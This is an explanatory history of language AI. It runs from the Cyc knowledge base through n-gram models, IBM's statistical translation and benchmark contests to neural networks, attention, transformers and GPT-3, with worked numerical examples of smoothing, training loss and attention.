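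They used the rule about the doctor's question to show how this would work. When the specialist enters the rule, Cyc prompts the specialist to define an interview question, and the specialist points to its existing entry for asking. That entry is connected to more general ones about communicating and remembering, which include the conditions that the listener understands, the speaker wants to communicate, and memories are accurate. Cyc collects these conditions and reverses each one to get a list of ways the rule could fail. For example, the patient may have misunderstood the question, not wanted to tell the truth, or remembered wrongly. Nobody has to think of these exceptions for this rule, because they follow from the program's general entries about communication and memory.

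To build the base, the team planned to start with about 400 varied articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, encoding both what each article stated and everything a reader needed to know to understand it. One example they discussed, from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. For Cyc to infer this, the base would have to include the facts that people react only to events they are aware of, that they must be alive to be aware of anything, and that news about famous people spreads, especially to their enemies.

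A larger staff of 10 to 50 people would then enter the other 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying and editing the entry for something similar. At one paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years, and the team allowed roughly a decade for the whole project. In 1985 an average article required dozens of new common-sense entries, but the team guessed that after a few thousand articles this would drop to about one new entry for every ten articles. If it didn't, they would have to rethink how they organised the knowledge to keep it from growing too large.

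Five years into the work, the article *Cyc* gave the target as about 100 million axioms, or basic statements. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that a hundred person-years of effort had produced about a million. One statement was that cutting a lump of peanut butter in half gives you two lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in half doesn't give you two tables. Another was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. The second is false during heart surgery, so Cyc treated each statement as true by default and only in certain contexts. The team had started with numerical certainty factors like MYCIN's but gave them up because dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

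A million is only a hundredth of the earlier target, but Lenat argued that the exact number didn't matter. Cyc included about a thousand occupations. The team entered a thousand statements such as "Surgeons are doctors", and one rule that two occupations are probably unrelated unless one is a type of the other. This saved them from entering a million statements such as "Doctors are rarely plumbers".

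Lenat also used Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen. He said word statistics couldn't resolve it, but a little knowledge of boxes and pens made it trivial. He thought learning in general depended on prior knowledge, so people had to "prime the pump" by writing the first million statements themselves. Starting in the mid-1990s, Cyc would then collect more knowledge by reading and by machine learning. Lenat wrote that the project was approaching this point and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

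Cyc never reached the point where it could learn on its own. Lenat's company, Cycorp, carried on the work, and its *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) describes a large team that had spent 35 years "painstakingly" writing tens of millions of rules. Liu's critical history of the project, *Cyc*, puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

These figures allow a rough check of the idea that knowledge would become easier to add. The team produced about 10,000 statements per person per year up to 1995, and about 15,000 on average over the whole project. The comparison is imperfect because the two counts may include different kinds of statement and the early team also had to design the system. But if a large knowledge base had made learning much easier, the rate should have risen by far more than half.

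Cyc did find practical uses. By 1995 a prototype could check databases for violations of common sense, such as an employee hired before their date of birth. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a company, Lucid, that was selling the technology. Lucid worked with the Cleveland Clinic on a system that let doctors search for patients for clinical studies by typing a request in English. The system was supposed to explain its choices with a chain of logical reasoning, much as MYCIN had. Lucid had to add new information to the knowledge base for this job, so three decades of collecting common sense had not removed the need for knowledge about each new subject. Lucid was also developing a personal assistant that it hoped would make fewer foolish mistakes than Apple's Siri.

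Cyc's supporters credit it with ambition and useful ideas. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* says organisations including the CIA and Goldman Sachs sought Cyc's help with preventing terrorism and detecting insider trading. In the same article, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later at Google, calls the project "incredibly courageous" and says that techniques with roots in Cyc, including ways to represent context and to reason on a large scale, have affected most people's lives. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agreed wholeheartedly with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, and described Cyc's use of logic as a very classic approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised.

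*Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Liu's summary of the original forecast, which was that Cyc would eventually read texts and even run scientific experiments by itself. Lenat repeatedly predicted that the breakthrough was close, but it never came. Liu considers the project a failure that produced no evidence of general intelligence, and thinks Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse.

Liu is right about the forecasts, which missed their stated dates by decades. It is harder to say exactly what failed. A defender could argue that 30 million statements were still too few, or that the team chose the wrong way to write them down, and Cycorp's secrecy makes either claim difficult to check. But at least one of the project's assumptions was wrong. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues wrote that an online encyclopedia would be of little use to Cyc, because AI programs could get practically nothing from raw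 text. That was true at the time, and they concluded that people would have to encode the world's knowledge by hand and that "there is no way to finesse this". Large language models later did learn from raw text. In one of his last papers before he died in 2023, Lenat proposed that developers combine them with a system like Cyc.

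## How did word counts replace hand-written language rules?

When Lenat and colleagues dismissed raw text in 1985, Frederick Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM had been using it for about ten years. "Two pens" and "too pens" sound the same in a recording, so the group needed a program to estimate which words were more likely. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2023) traces the practical use of language models back to speech recognition and cites a 1975 paper by Jelinek's group.

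The group used n-gram models, which predict each word from the word or few words before it. A grammarian might write a rule that a plural noun can follow "two", but an n-gram model has only a count of how often each word followed "two" in some collection of text.

### A model made from four sentences

Suppose the whole collection is:

- The toy was in the box.
- The box was in the hall.
- The ink was in the pen.
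- The baby was in the pen.

A bigram model works with pairs of words. To get the probability that "box" follows "the", it divides the number of times "the box" occurs by the number of times "the" occurs, which is 2/8, or 0.25. The probability of a longer string is the product of steps like this one. "The box was in the pen" isn't in the collection, but the model can still score it:

| Next word | What comes before | Count | Probability |
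|---|---|---|---|
| the | start of sentence | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| box | the | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| was | box | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| in | was | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| the | in | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| pen | the | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |

The product is 1/32, or about 0.03. A jumble such as "the was box in pen the" gets zero, because "was" never follows "the". The model therefore scores a reasonable new sentence above nonsense without using any rules of grammar.

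"The pen was in the box" also gets zero, even though it is good English. "Pen" occurs twice in the collection, both times at the end of a sentence, so "was" never follows it, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The collection was too small to include the pair "pen was".

Much larger collections have the same problem. IBM's translation program Candide used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports about 75 million different three-word sequences in Candide's training text, out of nearly 18 trillion that the vocabulary allowed. About 54 million of these occurred only once, so many equally ordinary sequences must have been missing by chance. When Candide translated new text, it often encountered sequences that were not in its training text.

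The remedy is smoothing, which takes a little probability from the sequences in the training text and gives it to the rest. One method mixes the count for a pair with the overall frequency of the single word. In the four sentences, "was" makes up 4 of the 24 words. If the program gives the pair a weight of 0.8 and the single word a weight of 0.2, the probability of "was" after "pen" becomes

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4/24 ≈ 0.033.

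With every step smoothed in this way, "the pen was in the box" has a probability of about 0.001 and "the box was in the pen" about 0.013. The first is still less likely, but no longer impossible. Candide combined counts for triples, pairs and single words, and added a small, equal share of probability for every word in the vocabulary.

Smoothing became a research subject of its own, and *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1999) compared the most widely used methods. Researchers usually measured progress by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* combined the best-known improvements and cut perplexity by 38 to 50% compared with a smoothed trigram model, but the combination cut the rate of wrong words by only 8.9%.

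Even a plain trigram model captures a surprising amount of English word order. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) took 38 sentences of up to ten words, shuffled the words of each, and had a trigram model pick the most probable order. The model restored 24 sentences exactly and kept the meaning of 8 more. In one failure, it turned "In our organization research has two missions" into "In our missions research organization has two". Any three neighbouring words in the reordered sentence look fairly normal, and the model could not check more than three at a time.

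### Translation as a noisy channel

The shuffling test came from a paper on translation that Jelinek wrote with Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and other IBM colleagues. Weaver had suggested in 1949 that statistics could help machines translate. Researchers soon dropped the idea for theoretical reasons, and in the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that statistical models could not account for grammar. Brown and his colleagues thought the real obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. Their own computers were about 100,000 times as fast as those of 1950.

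To translate a French sentence f, the program should find the English sentence e with the highest probability given f, written P(e | f). The IBM group approached this backwards. They imagined that the sentence had started out in English and that a noisy channel, like a bad telephone line, had turned it into French. The program has to guess the original. By Bayes' theorem,

P(e | f) = P(f | e) × P(e) / P(f).

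The French sentence is the same whichever English sentence the program considers, so P(f) doesn't affect the choice. The program therefore looks for the e that maximises

P(f | e) × P(e).

P(e) comes from a language model, such as a bigram model of English. P(f | e) comes from a translation model, which estimates how likely e is to produce f. The same formula applies in speech recognition, with the recorded sound in place of the French sentence.

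Reversing the problem lets each model make up for the other's weaknesses. Given "Jean aime Marie", a crude translation model might score "loves John Mary" nearly as high as "John loves Mary", but the language model will give the second a much higher probability. The language model can also learn from any English text, which is far more plentiful than the paired translations the translation model needs.

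The group took its sentence pairs from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which the law requires in both English and French. They obtained about 100 million words of English with the corresponding French, and matched about three million pairs of sentences, mostly by length. Nobody had marked which French word went with which English word. The program worked that out with a procedure called expectation-maximisation, which starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it.

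The pairs "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur" show how it works. The program first assumes that each English word is equally likely to produce any of the three French words, so the probability that "the" produces "la" is 1/3. It then splits each French word evenly between the two English words in its pair. "The" gets half of "la" from each pair, plus half of "maison" and half of "fleur". That makes 1 for "la" out of a total of 2, so the probability rises to 1/2. In the next round, the program splits the French words in proportion to the new probabilities. More of "maison" goes to "house" and more of "fleur" to "flower", so the probability that "the" produces "la" rises to 3/5. It keeps rising with more rounds.

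Brown and colleagues ran this procedure on 40,000 real sentence pairs, with 9,000 words in each language. The program found that "the" most often becomes "le" or "la", and that "not" usually produces two French words, typically "ne" and "pas". It also gave "hear" a 99% chance of becoming "bravo", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" in approval and French-speaking members shout "Bravo!" A linguist would probably not have thought of this rule, which is wrong almost everywhere outside parliament.

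The formula contains no rules written by linguists. The group chose which quantities to estimate, such as how many French words an English word produces and how far words move in the sentence, and then estimated their values from the text. The knowledge of French and English came from the parliament's translators through their ordinary work, so nobody had to interview them.

The early translations were poor. In a 1990 test with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, the program translated 73 French sentences. Only 4 matched the official translation exactly, although the researchers considered 48% of the results reasonable. Where the official translation was "You need all the help you can get", the program produced "You need of the whole benefits available".

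By 1994 the group had also brought back some hand-written linguistic rules. Candide had been learning separately that "speaks" becomes "parle" and "speak" becomes "parlent", which wasted data, so the group added a stage that replaced each verb with its basic form and a marker for the tense. Other steps rearranged the English to look more like French. For example, "my aunt's pen" became something like "pen 's my aunt", to match "le stylo de ma tante". The program translated things like names and numbers by rule, but it still learned its other translations from examples.

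### Scored contests

Expert-system projects had mostly set their own tests, but translation researchers increasingly had to compete on the same texts. From 1991, DARPA funded three translation projects with very different methods. Candide relied on statistics. Pangloss, from three American universities, used hand-built knowledge and linguistic analysis. Lingstat, from Dragon Systems, combined statistics with linguistics. The evaluations also included commercial systems for comparison.

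The organisers needed several attempts to find a fair way of scoring the machine translation systems. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes how they first had professionals translate English articles into French, Spanish and Japanese for the machines to translate back. But when information went missing, nobody could tell whether the machine or the professional had lost it. The organisers also tried panels of expert translators, who were hard to recruit and rarely agreed.

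The organisers settled on ordinary English speakers as judges, and they didn't need to know the other language. The judges assessed how natural each sentence was (fluency) and how much of the meaning of an expert translation it preserved (adequacy), and answered multiple-choice questions about each text (comprehension). For adequacy, they compared short fragments, whose length the organisers chose to avoid favouring either linguistic or statistical methods.

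Candide's main rival in French was Systran, a commercial system based on hand-written rules and large dictionaries. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) reports the 1992 and 1993 results, and White and colleagues report those for January 1994. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| French to English, fully automatic | Candide | Systran |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency, 1992 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
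| Adequacy, 1992 | 0.575 | 0.686 |
| Fluency, 1993 | 0.580 | 0.540 |
| Adequacy, 1993 | 0.670 | 0.743 |
| Comprehension, 1993 | 0.729 | 0.813 |
| Comprehension, January 1994 | 0.781 | 0.684 |

In the first two years, Candide produced smoother English, as expected of a program with a language model, but Systran preserved more of the meaning. Candide overtook Systran in comprehension in January 1994, but another commercial system, XLT, still beat Candide on all three measures, scoring 0.851 for comprehension. *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation* (White, 1995) describes a larger test in August 1994, in which Candide did about as well as the mature commercial systems. After about five years of work, IBM had caught up with the rule-based approach but had not clearly beaten it.

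White concluded from the series that the systems with the most "training" did best, whatever their method. Candide's training was a huge collection of translated text, and Systran's was years of work on its dictionaries. White wondered how much of the systems' success came from the method and how much from the amount of knowledge. Feigenbaum had made a similar point about expert systems. If he was right, the approach that could add knowledge more easily had a good chance of doing better.

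By 2005 the statistical systems were far ahead. That year's contest, one of an annual series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used 100 news articles in Arabic and 100 in Chinese. A program scored the translations with BLEU, a measure IBM had developed. BLEU counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations of the same text, and 1 is the best possible score. Teams could use it as often as they liked without paying judges. These are some of the official scores that NIST (2005) published for the track in which all the teams could draw on the same pool of training data:

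| Team | Arabic to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.5131 | 0.3531 |
| University of Southern California | 0.4657 | 0.3073 |
| IBM | 0.4646 | 0.2571 |
| University of Edinburgh | 0.3970 | 0.2513 |
| Systran | 0.1079 | 0.1471 |

Google had entered for the first time. Och (2005) explains in a Google blog post, *The machines do the translating*, that the company's system learned from documents and their translations. Edinburgh's result may be more telling, because its group was newly formed. Koehn, Axelrod and colleagues report in *Edinburgh System Description for the 2005 NIST MT Evaluation* that the group took over most of a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked on it for two months. Edinburgh's Arabic score was still more than three and a half times Systran's.

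The scores exaggerate the difference in quality. By 2005 the statistical systems translated phrases instead of single words, and Saphra and colleagues note that researchers were already warning that BLEU might favour such systems. Developers could also tune statistical systems directly for BLEU. NIST warned against treating the contest as a test of products, and Systran was translating different languages from the one it had handled so well in the 1990s. But according to NIST, BLEU generally ranked systems in the same order as human judges did, and a bias in the scoring seems unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

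### More text or better algorithms?

At Microsoft, Michele Banko and Eric Brill had to decide whether to improve a grammar checker by working on better algorithms or collecting more text. They tested this on words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right choice, so they could get labelled examples without labelling them by hand, by hiding the word and having the program restore it.

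Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained four learning programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". They used up to a billion words of training text, a thousand times as many as anyone had used for this task. One program looked only at the words immediately before and after the missing word. All four were still improving at a billion words. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% with a million words to 98.8% with a billion, removing about two thirds of the errors. Accuracy on "among" and "between" rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

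More sophisticated methods helped less as the amount of text grew. Letting three of the programs vote improved results on small collections but worsened them on the largest. Banko and Brill proposed that the field put more effort into building large labelled collections and less into comparing algorithms on small ones. Three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, later made a more general case for data.

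This was only one fairly simple task, and it depended on having labels that needed no human annotation. When Banko and Brill had the programs label most of the text themselves, accuracy improved for a while and then fell. A language model also needs no human annotation, because the next word in the text is always the right answer. A reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, found that even a billion words were too few to give a stable frequency for some individual words.

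Franz Och, who had joined Google in 2004, presented a similar result for translation in a 2005 talk. A chart showed accuracy rising by about the same amount each time Google doubled the text behind its language model. The largest model used well over a trillion words and more than a thousand processor cores. *First Tragedy, then Parse* includes a first-hand account of people in the audience visibly shaken by the thought that years of their research no longer mattered.

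Google's NIST results fit this account less neatly. The company also entered a track that allowed any publicly available training data, and its scores were almost the same, at 0.5137 for Arabic and 0.3516 for Chinese. It's hard to say how much this matters without knowing how much text Google added. If each doubling of the training text brings only a small gain, we wouldn't expect a moderate addition to raise the scores much.

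Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, took the approach further by building n-gram models from up to two trillion tokens of text, with as many as 300 billion different sequences. Smoothing took so much computation at that size that the team used a crude method they called Stupid Backoff. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explain the method in a patent application with the same title. If the model has no record of a five-word sequence, the program drops the first word, looks up the remaining four, and multiplies the result by a penalty, which can be a fixed number. The results no longer add up to 1 as probabilities should, but the program only uses them to compare candidate translations.

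Saphra and colleagues call this period the first era of large language models. They point out that two trillion tokens is comparable to the training data of much more recent models, which also improve steadily as their data doubles. The older models differed mainly in that they used stored counts instead of a neural network and were rarely products in themselves. Google's language model, for example, helped a translation system choose between candidate sentences, but people couldn't ask it questions directly.

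During these years, many academic researchers tried to improve statistical translation by adding knowledge of grammar or meaning. This often helped when they had little text to train on, and Google then tested the promising ideas on its much larger collections of text. According to Saphra and colleagues, none of the ideas lasted. When Google replaced statistical translation with neural networks, the old system was still essentially a table of phrases.

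### What the counts left out

An n-gram model treats every word as a separate item. Brown and colleagues pointed out that theirs treated "va", "vais" and "vont", all forms of the French verb for "go", as unrelated. Thousands of examples of "va" therefore did nothing to improve its handling of "vont". Candide's hand-written steps dealt with verb endings, but they didn't help with words that are similar only in meaning, such as "box" and "crate". The group also had a program sort each language's words into about 50 classes, which Candide used to work out word order, but classes that broad can't capture much of what boxes and crates have in common.

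Context was the other difficulty. Each extra word multiplies the number of possible sequences by the size of the vocabulary, so most long sequences never occur even in an enormous collection of text. Berger and colleagues knew that "run" needs different translations in "run the program" and "run the race". They built a separate model that checked the surrounding words, but it took so much computing time that they did this only for the 2,000 most common English words.

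Bar-Hillel's sentence was a translation problem, so it is a fair test of these methods. French uses "stylo" for a writing pen and "parc" for a playpen. To translate "The box was in the pen", a program like IBM's first one, with a trigram model of French, must choose between "dans le stylo" and "dans le parc". The language model scores the noun using only the two words before it, "dans le", and the translation model uses "pen" without its neighbours. The word "box" has no effect on the choice, so the program would pick the same French noun in "The ink was in the pen" and get one of the two sentences wrong.

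A five-word sequence is just long enough to include the French for both "box" and "playpen", as in "boîte était dans le parc". This helps if the training text contains that sequence. Otherwise, the program falls back on shorter sequences, which leave out "boîte". It also can't use Little John's search for his toy box, because that comes two sentences earlier. And if John had kept his toys in a crate, the program would need new counts for "caisse", because it has no record that "caisse" and "boîte" are similar.

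## How does predicting the next word teach a network?

A neural language model turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training gives words with similar uses, such as "box" and "crate", similar vectors, so the model doesn't need separate counts for each word. It learns these vectors, and the connection strengths that combine them, by repeating one small step an enormous number of times.

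### One training step

Suppose a network has to continue "The box was in the" and can choose only among "pen", "hall" and "was". (GPT-2, a model from 2019, chose among 50,257 tokens.) The network looks up the vector for each word so far, passes these vectors through its layers, and produces a score for each possible next token. Say the scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1.

A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are always positive and add up to 1.

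The training program then checks which token came next and calculates the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. If the next word was "pen", the loss is −ln 0.66, or about 0.42; for "was", it is about 2.32. The loss would be zero if the network had given the correct token a probability of 1.

| Next token | Score | Probability | Push on the score if "pen" came next | Push on the score if "was" came next |
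|---|---|---|---|---|
| pen | 2.0 | 0.66 | +0.34 | −0.66 |
| hall | 1.0 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| was | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.90 |

Training pushes the correct token's score up with a strength of 1 minus its probability, and pushes every other token's score down with a strength equal to that token's probability. The network therefore changes very little after a confident correct prediction and a lot after a confident mistake.

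The network calculates the scores from its parameters, so the program has to change the parameters to change the scores. It works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter affected the loss, a procedure called backpropagation, and then shifts each one slightly. If a step moved the scores by the amounts in the table for "pen", the probability of "pen" would rise to 0.77 and the loss would fall to 0.26. Real steps are usually much smaller, because the same parameters also have to work for every other sentence.

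### Similar words share evidence

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) used this procedure in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* to address the main weakness of n-gram models. They wanted a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" to assign almost as high a probability to "A dog was running in a room". The sentences share only the word "in", so a model that counts word pairs learns nothing about the second from the first.

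The network gave each word a vector of 30 to 100 numbers, which started out random. Each training step adjusted the vectors of the words before the one being predicted, along with the network's connection strengths. "Cat" and "dog" tend to come before the same sorts of words, so training pushes their vectors in similar directions. A small change in a vector changes the network's output only slightly, so most of what the network learns about "cat" also applies to "dog". The same happens with "bedroom" and "room", or "is" and "was". If six words in a sentence each have one close neighbour, training on that sentence also makes the 63 other sentences formed by swapping in those neighbours more likely.

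On a varied collection of about 1.2 million English words, the best network had a perplexity of 252, against 312 for the best n-gram model. On a larger collection of news, the figures were 109 and 117. Both network results came from averaging the network's predictions with those of a trigram model, which worked better than using the network alone. The network also improved when it used four previous words instead of two, but the n-gram models did not.

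But the news experiment took three weeks on 40 processors and produced a fairly small gain. N-gram models stayed in wide use for years. *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for Training Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2012) reports that neural models were by then routinely beating them.

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) at Google introduced a method, known as word2vec, that learned word vectors with much less computation. They removed the layer of units that required much of the calculation. One version of their program averaged the vectors of the four words on each side of a gap and predicted the missing word. Another started from one word and predicted its neighbours. They knew of no earlier design that had trained on more than a few hundred million words, and theirs trained on 1.6 billion in less than a day.

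Arithmetic on word vectors also turned out to capture relationships between words. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word other than those three is "queen". Mikolov and colleagues tested this with nearly 20,000 questions. On those about meaning, such as matching countries to their capitals or currencies, the version that predicted neighbours got 55% right without being given a list of capitals. An older kind of neural network, also without a list, got 9% after training on the same text.

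However, word2vec gives each word a single vector, a list of numbers that is the same in every sentence. The vector for "pen" therefore mixes the meanings "writing instrument" and "playpen".

### From a running memory to attention

Bengio's network could use only a fixed number of previous words. A recurrent network removes this limit by reading one word at a time and updating a memory. The network calculates this memory, a vector, from the new word and the previous memory. In simple recurrent networks, the influence of early words is hard to preserve. The LSTM, short for "long short-term memory", has extra units that control what the network keeps and discards.

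*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used LSTMs to translate whole sentences without a table of phrases. One LSTM compressed an English sentence into 8,000 numbers. A second started from those numbers and produced the French translation one word at a time. Five such networks together scored 34.8 out of 100 on BLEU, against 33.3 for a statistical phrase-based system. This was the first time a purely neural system had beaten a phrase-based one in a large test, although the best system of any kind scored 37.0.

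Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that compressing a sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers was a bottleneck. When they built a network that did this, its translations got much worse as sentences got longer. One long English sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients, based on the doctor's status as a health care worker. The network translated the beginning well, but the end of its French version referred to someone's state of health instead of the doctor's status.

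They kept a vector for each English word in the sentence. Before writing each French word, the network calculated a weighted average of these vectors, giving the most weight to the words most relevant to that choice. They called this attention. In translating "the man", for example, the network gave weight to both English words when it chose "l'", which is the correct article only because the next word is "homme". Attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and the network no longer did particularly badly on long sentences.

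Sutskever and colleagues had handled long sentences without attention, so the bottleneck could be overcome in other ways. Their network was larger, and they fed it each English sentence backwards, which put the first English words close to the first French ones. Reversing the sentences alone raised a single network's translation score from 25.9 to 30.6. Attention was a more general solution because it gave the network direct access to any word in the sentence.

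Both systems still had a running memory, which made training slow. A network can't calculate its memory after word 500 until it has finished word 499. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and that extra processors can't remove the wait. This was a bad match for graphics chips, which are fast because they do many calculations at once.

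*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a design that removed the running memory and relied on attention to connect the words.

To see how it works, take the word "pen" in "The box was in the pen". The network multiplies each word's vector by three learned tables of numbers to produce three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "pen" with the key for each word by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. This gives each word a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the new vector for "pen" is the weighted average of the values. For all the words at once, the formula is

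Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large.

Suppose that, when the network updates "pen", the scores are 2.0 for "box", 1.0 for "pen" itself and 0.1 for "was", and ignore the other words. The weights are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, as in the training step above. Suppose also that each value has just two numbers, the first for writing and the second for enclosures:

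- "box" has (0, 1)
- "pen" has (0.5, 0.5)
- "was" has (0, 0)

The weighted average is (0.12, 0.78), so the new vector for "pen" mostly means an enclosure. If the sentence is "The ink was in the pen" and "ink" has the value (1, 0) and the same score, the result is (0.78, 0.12). The same word gets a different vector in each sentence, which word2vec could not do. Real vectors are much longer, and their individual numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.

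Bar-Hillel's "The inkstand was in the pen" is harder, because the network also has to track word order. Transformers can do this because they add information about position to each word's vector and repeat the attention step in many layers, each working on the results of the one before. The original had six layers in the part that read the sentence, with eight separate attention calculations in each. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), a post by one of the inventors, describes a similar success with "it". The French pronoun depends on whether "it" refers to an animal or a street, and the transformer chose correctly in a pair of sentences that Google Translate got wrong at the time.

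The design also suits next-word prediction. During training, the program blocks each position from using any later words. The network can then predict the second word from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, all at the same time. Vaswani and colleagues trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. It scored 41.8 on English-to-French translation, slightly above the best earlier combination of networks, with about a fiftieth of the calculation. But attention compares every pair of positions, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the number of comparisons.

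### Why grammar isn't enough

A network that had learned only grammar would do badly on the last word of these passages:

- "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi."
- "Anna had 17 stamps. She bought 25 more, which brought her collection to 42."
- "John left his toy box in the hall and went out. While he was away, his sister moved it to the pen. He came back and looked for it in the hall."

Where a sentence needs the name of a city, grammar allows any city, and where it needs the answer to a sum, grammar allows any number. If the next word is what John wrongly believes is in a box, a network that kept track only of the box's contents would predict "pen", the object actually inside. If the answer to a sum is "42", a network that can't add and spreads its probability evenly over 100 numbers has a loss of about 4.6. A network that can add has a loss close to zero, so training favours any change to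 the parameters that helps with addition.

Learning to predict the next word doesn't guarantee that the network will learn to add. It could memorise the capital of Kenya, and perhaps many common sums. But there are 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers, and most of the sums are rare in ordinary text, so at some point a general method uses the parameters better than a list does. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, called language modelling "AI-complete" in *AI Transformed*, an interview in The Batch. The term means that solving the problem fully, which real training never does, would take every ability that AI researchers are trying to produce.

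### From one model per task to one for all

Until 2018, researchers usually built a separate network for each language task. They might start from ready-made word vectors, but the rest of the network had to learn from labelled examples of that task.

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained OpenAI's first GPT, a transformer, to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it, continuing its training on labelled examples of one task at a time, with only small additions to the network. The same starting model beat systems designed for particular tasks on 9 of 12 tests. It improved the best result for choosing the right ending to a short story by 8.9 percentage points. It did worse than an earlier system on one test with only 2,490 training examples, so pretraining had not removed the need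 for labelled data.

Google's BERT, from the same year, instead learned to predict words hidden within a passage, using the words on both sides. This suited tasks such as classifying a text or finding an answer in it, but BERT was not designed to write text from left to right. Both models still needed fine-tuning for each task, typically with thousands of labelled examples or more.

GPT-2 (2019) performed tasks without fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues argued that ordinary web pages contain demonstrations of many tasks. A page might quote a French sentence and then give the English. To predict the English well, a model has to translate, even though nobody has labelled the passage as a translation exercise. In theory, a model that predicted such text perfectly would also perform the tasks in it perfectly. It was unclear how close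 training could get to this in practice.

GPT-2 did surprisingly well on some tasks. Given a passage and some questions about it, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on a test of conversational question answering. That matched or beat three of four comparison systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 examples. On LAMBADA, a test where people need about 50 tokens of context to guess the last word of a passage, GPT-2 got 53% right, while the best earlier language model got 19%. A filter that ruled out words unlikely to end a sentence raised GPT-2's score to 63%. But it answered only about 4% of the questions correctly on a harder test of factual knowledge.

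GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether it could pick up a task from its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. On LAMBADA, many of GPT-2's errors had been reasonable continuations that weren't the last word of the sentence. The team therefore started the prompt with completed examples, such as "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend", followed by a blank and the answer "Bob". After several of these, GPT-3 usually filled the next blank with a single suitable word. The examples didn't change its parameters, and affected the answer only because they were part of the text it was continuing.

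These are some of the results, as percentages or scores out of 100. The last column gives the scores of the best earlier systems, most of which had been trained specifically for the test.

| Test | GPT-3, no examples | One example | Several examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
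| Natural Questions (detailed facts) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

One model could now attempt all of these tasks, although specialised systems still did far better on some. Including a single example in the prompt lowered its score on LAMBADA, perhaps because the model needed several to recognise the pattern. Brown, Mann and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from its prompt or recognising tasks from its training. Either way, a user could give it a new task in a minute, without the dataset that fine-tuning required.

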